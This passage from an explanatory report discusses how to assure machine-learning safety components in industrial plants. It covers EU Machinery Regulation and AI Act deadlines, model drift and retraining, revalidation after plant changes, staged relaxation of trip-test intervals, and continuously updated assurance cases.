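Machinery is a little further ahead. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) lists possible uses, such as monitoring the danger zone of a circular saw, and reports that companies already use some of them as assistance functions. An assistance function is an extra, so the machine has to be safe enough without it. Wolny and colleagues expect that some may later qualify as safety functions, but they found no detailed safety case for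 AI in machinery. Manufacturers therefore have no accepted public case to copy. Someone may still have approved such a function, since companies rarely publish their safety cases.

### What EU law requires

Two EU laws matter most for a learned safety component in a machine. The Machinery Regulation covers the safety of machines in general, and the AI Act covers AI in all kinds of products. In July 2026 the European Union changed how the two laws apply together and postponed some of the AI Act's requirements. The dates below are current as of December 2026.

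| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, but not its requirements for high-risk systems |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, which replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's requirements for uses that it lists as high-risk, including safety components in electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products, and equivalent requirements for machinery |

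Under the AI Act, a safety component of a regulated product is high-risk if product law requires a third party to assess the product. The provider must then manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its data, keep records and tell users about its limits. The system must allow human oversight and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. The Act sets no maximum miss rate, so the manufacturer has to derive and justify one.

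For machinery, these requirements will no longer apply directly. The European Union has told the European Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation, including rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explainer from a French occupational-risk organisation, says manufacturers should in principle not need two assessments of the same component. It adds that the real effect depends on rules the Commission has yet to write.

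The Machinery Regulation requires a third-party assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. Wolny and colleagues interpret this as covering only systems that continue to learn in use, which would exclude a frozen people detector. A frozen detector may still need the assessment if no harmonised standard covers it. A harmonised standard is one that the EU recognises as a way to meet a law, so authorities presume that products following it comply with that law.

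Few such standards exist for AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, shows that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026, and were still developing the rest. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act. A manufacturer designing a people detector today therefore knows the general requirements, but in most areas has no recognised way to show that the detector meets them.

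Wolny and colleagues also object that neither law includes an explanation of why a machine that meets its requirements would be safe. They recommend a safety case to fill this gap, although safety cases are rare in machine building and the main machinery standards don't require them. They warn that even a manufacturer who follows the available guidance can't be sure an assessor will find the argument strong enough.

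### Drift and retraining

After approval, the plant keeps changing while the monitor's parameters stay the same. A worn pump vibrates more, the cooling water gets warmer in summer, and a replacement sensor may read half a degree too low. Engineers use the term drift for such changes in a model's inputs or in what those inputs mean. Drift can make test results out of date.

Drift that makes the monitor too sensitive is easy to notice. The plant expects about 53 false alarms a year, and a month with 12 or more would occur by chance only about once in 500 months. A loss of sensitivity is more dangerous and much harder to detect. If the miss rate rose tenfold, from 0.5% to 5%, the plant would still wait 20 years on average for the first miss. False alarms might also become rarer, which the staff would probably welcome. The owner should therefore investigate an unexplained fall in false alarms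 as well as a rise, and use a runtime check to compare current sensor readings with the test data.

Retraining the model on recent data is the obvious remedy for drift, but it can introduce unrelated errors. The model uses many of the same parameters to recognise different faults, so training it on a new pump's vibration may also change how it responds to a stuck valve. Nobody can tell in advance whether new data will make the model perform worse or make it more robust. ONR cites an earlier sandbox in which participants noted that new data with a different level of noise can worsen performance, while natural variation in the data may make a system more robust.

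The plant's 1,492 test demands are therefore evidence for only one version of the model. The developers can quickly run a new version on the same demands, provided they haven't used those demands to retrain it or to choose between versions. They also have to decide whether to use each new failure the plant records to train the next version or to test it, because they can't use it for both.

The owner can limit the damage retraining could do. Suppose the plant installs a new type of pump beside the old one. The developers could train a separate model for the new pump and use a conventional switch to select the model for whichever pump is running. The new model would need its own tests, but the old model and its test results would remain unchanged.

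### Deciding what to check again

Repeating every check after every change would be so expensive that owners might put off useful improvements. ONR says not every change needs complete revalidation. It recommends an impact assessment, in which engineers work out whether a change affects the system's inputs, the quality of its data, the model's behaviour or the safety functions that depend on it. The assurance case helps because it records which claims rely on which evidence.

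| Change at the plant | Claims in doubt | What to check before use |
|---|---|---|
| New alarm display, same model | Operators respond correctly and in time | Drills with the new display |
| New temperature sensor of the same type | Shared faults are rare | Calibration, and comparison with the trip's own sensor |
| Different type of pump | The test covers the plant's conditions; cooling fails once a year | Tests with failures of the new pump, and its reliability record |
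| New software library, same parameters | The installed model is the tested one | All 1,492 demands, with the same outputs as before |
| Retrained model | Every claim that relies on the test results | A full test, and drills if alarms now come later |

Only the last change requires a full test of the model, because retraining can cause unrelated errors that a partial test, such as one limited to new-pump failures, would miss.

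It is safer to compare every change to the plant with the conditions in the approved case than only with the plant's previous state. Otherwise, ten changes may each look harmless even though together they leave the plant very different from the one in the tests. Moving the monitor to another plant is a large change from the approved conditions. ONR expects a new assessment when someone transfers an AI system to a different application, although experience from the first application may speed up the assessment.

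The law can discourage useful changes. Under rules the European Union adopted in July 2026, most high-risk systems already on the market when the AI Act's requirements start to apply are exempt from them unless their design changes significantly. The rules don't say whether retraining counts as a significant change. If it does, a supplier could avoid the requirements by not retraining an old model, even as conditions in the plant gradually change.

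### Relaxing controls in stages

An owner who is unsure about a monitor can start with strict controls and relax them as evidence accumulates. ONR recommends this for autonomous waste sorting, where early operation can show how often the AI makes each kind of mistake. Operators have to plan for these changes from the start, because a facility built around one fixed procedure may be hard to change.

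Suppose the plant's assessor doesn't trust the simulator and accepts only the 40 real cooling failures from similar plants, all of which the monitor reported. Those failures support a claim that the monitor's miss rate is at most 7.2%. To meet the safety target with operators who fail on 1% of alarms, technicians would have to test the trip about every three weeks. Now suppose ten similar plants install the same version of the monitor and share their records, adding ten real cooling failures a year to the evidence. The table shows how the time between trip tests could grow if the monitor misses none of them.

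| Time in service | Real failures reported | Upper limit on the miss rate | Trip test needed every |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 7.2% | 22 days |
| After 5 years | 90 | 3.3% | 43 days |
| After 10 years | 140 | 2.1% | 59 days |
| After 56 years | 600 | 0.5% | 4 months |

The plants could double the interval after five years, but they would need more than half a century to reach the four months in the owner's original case. Nobody will leave a model unchanged for that long. If the developers retrain it after five years, the evidence for the new version starts with only those of the 90 failures that they kept out of its training.

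The same calculation shows when to tighten the controls again. If the monitor missed one of the 90 failures, the limit would be 5.2% instead of 3.3%, and technicians would have to test the trip about once a month. The owner should agree on such rules with the assessor in advance, because after a miss people may be tempted to call the failure a special case and leave it out.

Other controls could change sooner. The owner could use the alarm logs to tell within months whether the false alarm rate was close to the expected 53 a year, and then decide whether to end shadow running.

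### Continuously updated cases

Some researchers want to connect the assurance case to operating data, so that its estimates change as results arrive. Herd and colleagues' 2026 method, CUBICS, can update the estimate of a detector's success rate in each combination of weather and lighting. Wolny and colleagues suggest identifying gaps in the knowledge behind a safety case's reasoning, such as how often dangerous situations occur, and collecting field data on them. Their proposal would help the plant's owner more than CUBICS would, because many of the weakest statements in the plant's case are about the plant and its operators.

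To update the case, somebody must find out whether the monitor was right. At the plant, if the trip shuts the process down because of a cooling failure and there was no earlier alarm, the monitor missed the failure. Weld inspection has no such signal, since a defect that the AI cleared may stay hidden for years. If the case were updated automatically from the reviewed images alone, the data would include the AI's false alarms but hardly any of its misses, so confidence could rise while the system was getting worse.

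Rare events also make updates unreliable. A plant that averages one cooling failure a year will have three or more in about 8% of years. If the owner automatically tripled the demand rate in the case after such a year, they might make expensive changes because of bad luck, but if they waited for firm evidence, they could miss a real increase for several years.

New data can change the numbers in an assurance argument, but an engineer has to add any missing branches. For example, if operators sometimes close the wrong valve while investigating a false alarm, the count of cooling failures in the case will rise, but the engineer still has to discover the cause and add the new hazard. Drift in unmeasured conditions causes the same problem because the software has no field for those conditions.

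Continuous updating also makes it less clear what the assessor approved. Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. It makes an exception for systems that continue to learn, if the provider specified the changes in advance and included them in the original assessment. The plant's owner could use a similar rule for the assurance case. The software could shorten the interval between trip tests by itself, since that only makes the plant safer, but an engineer and the assessor would have to approve any increase.
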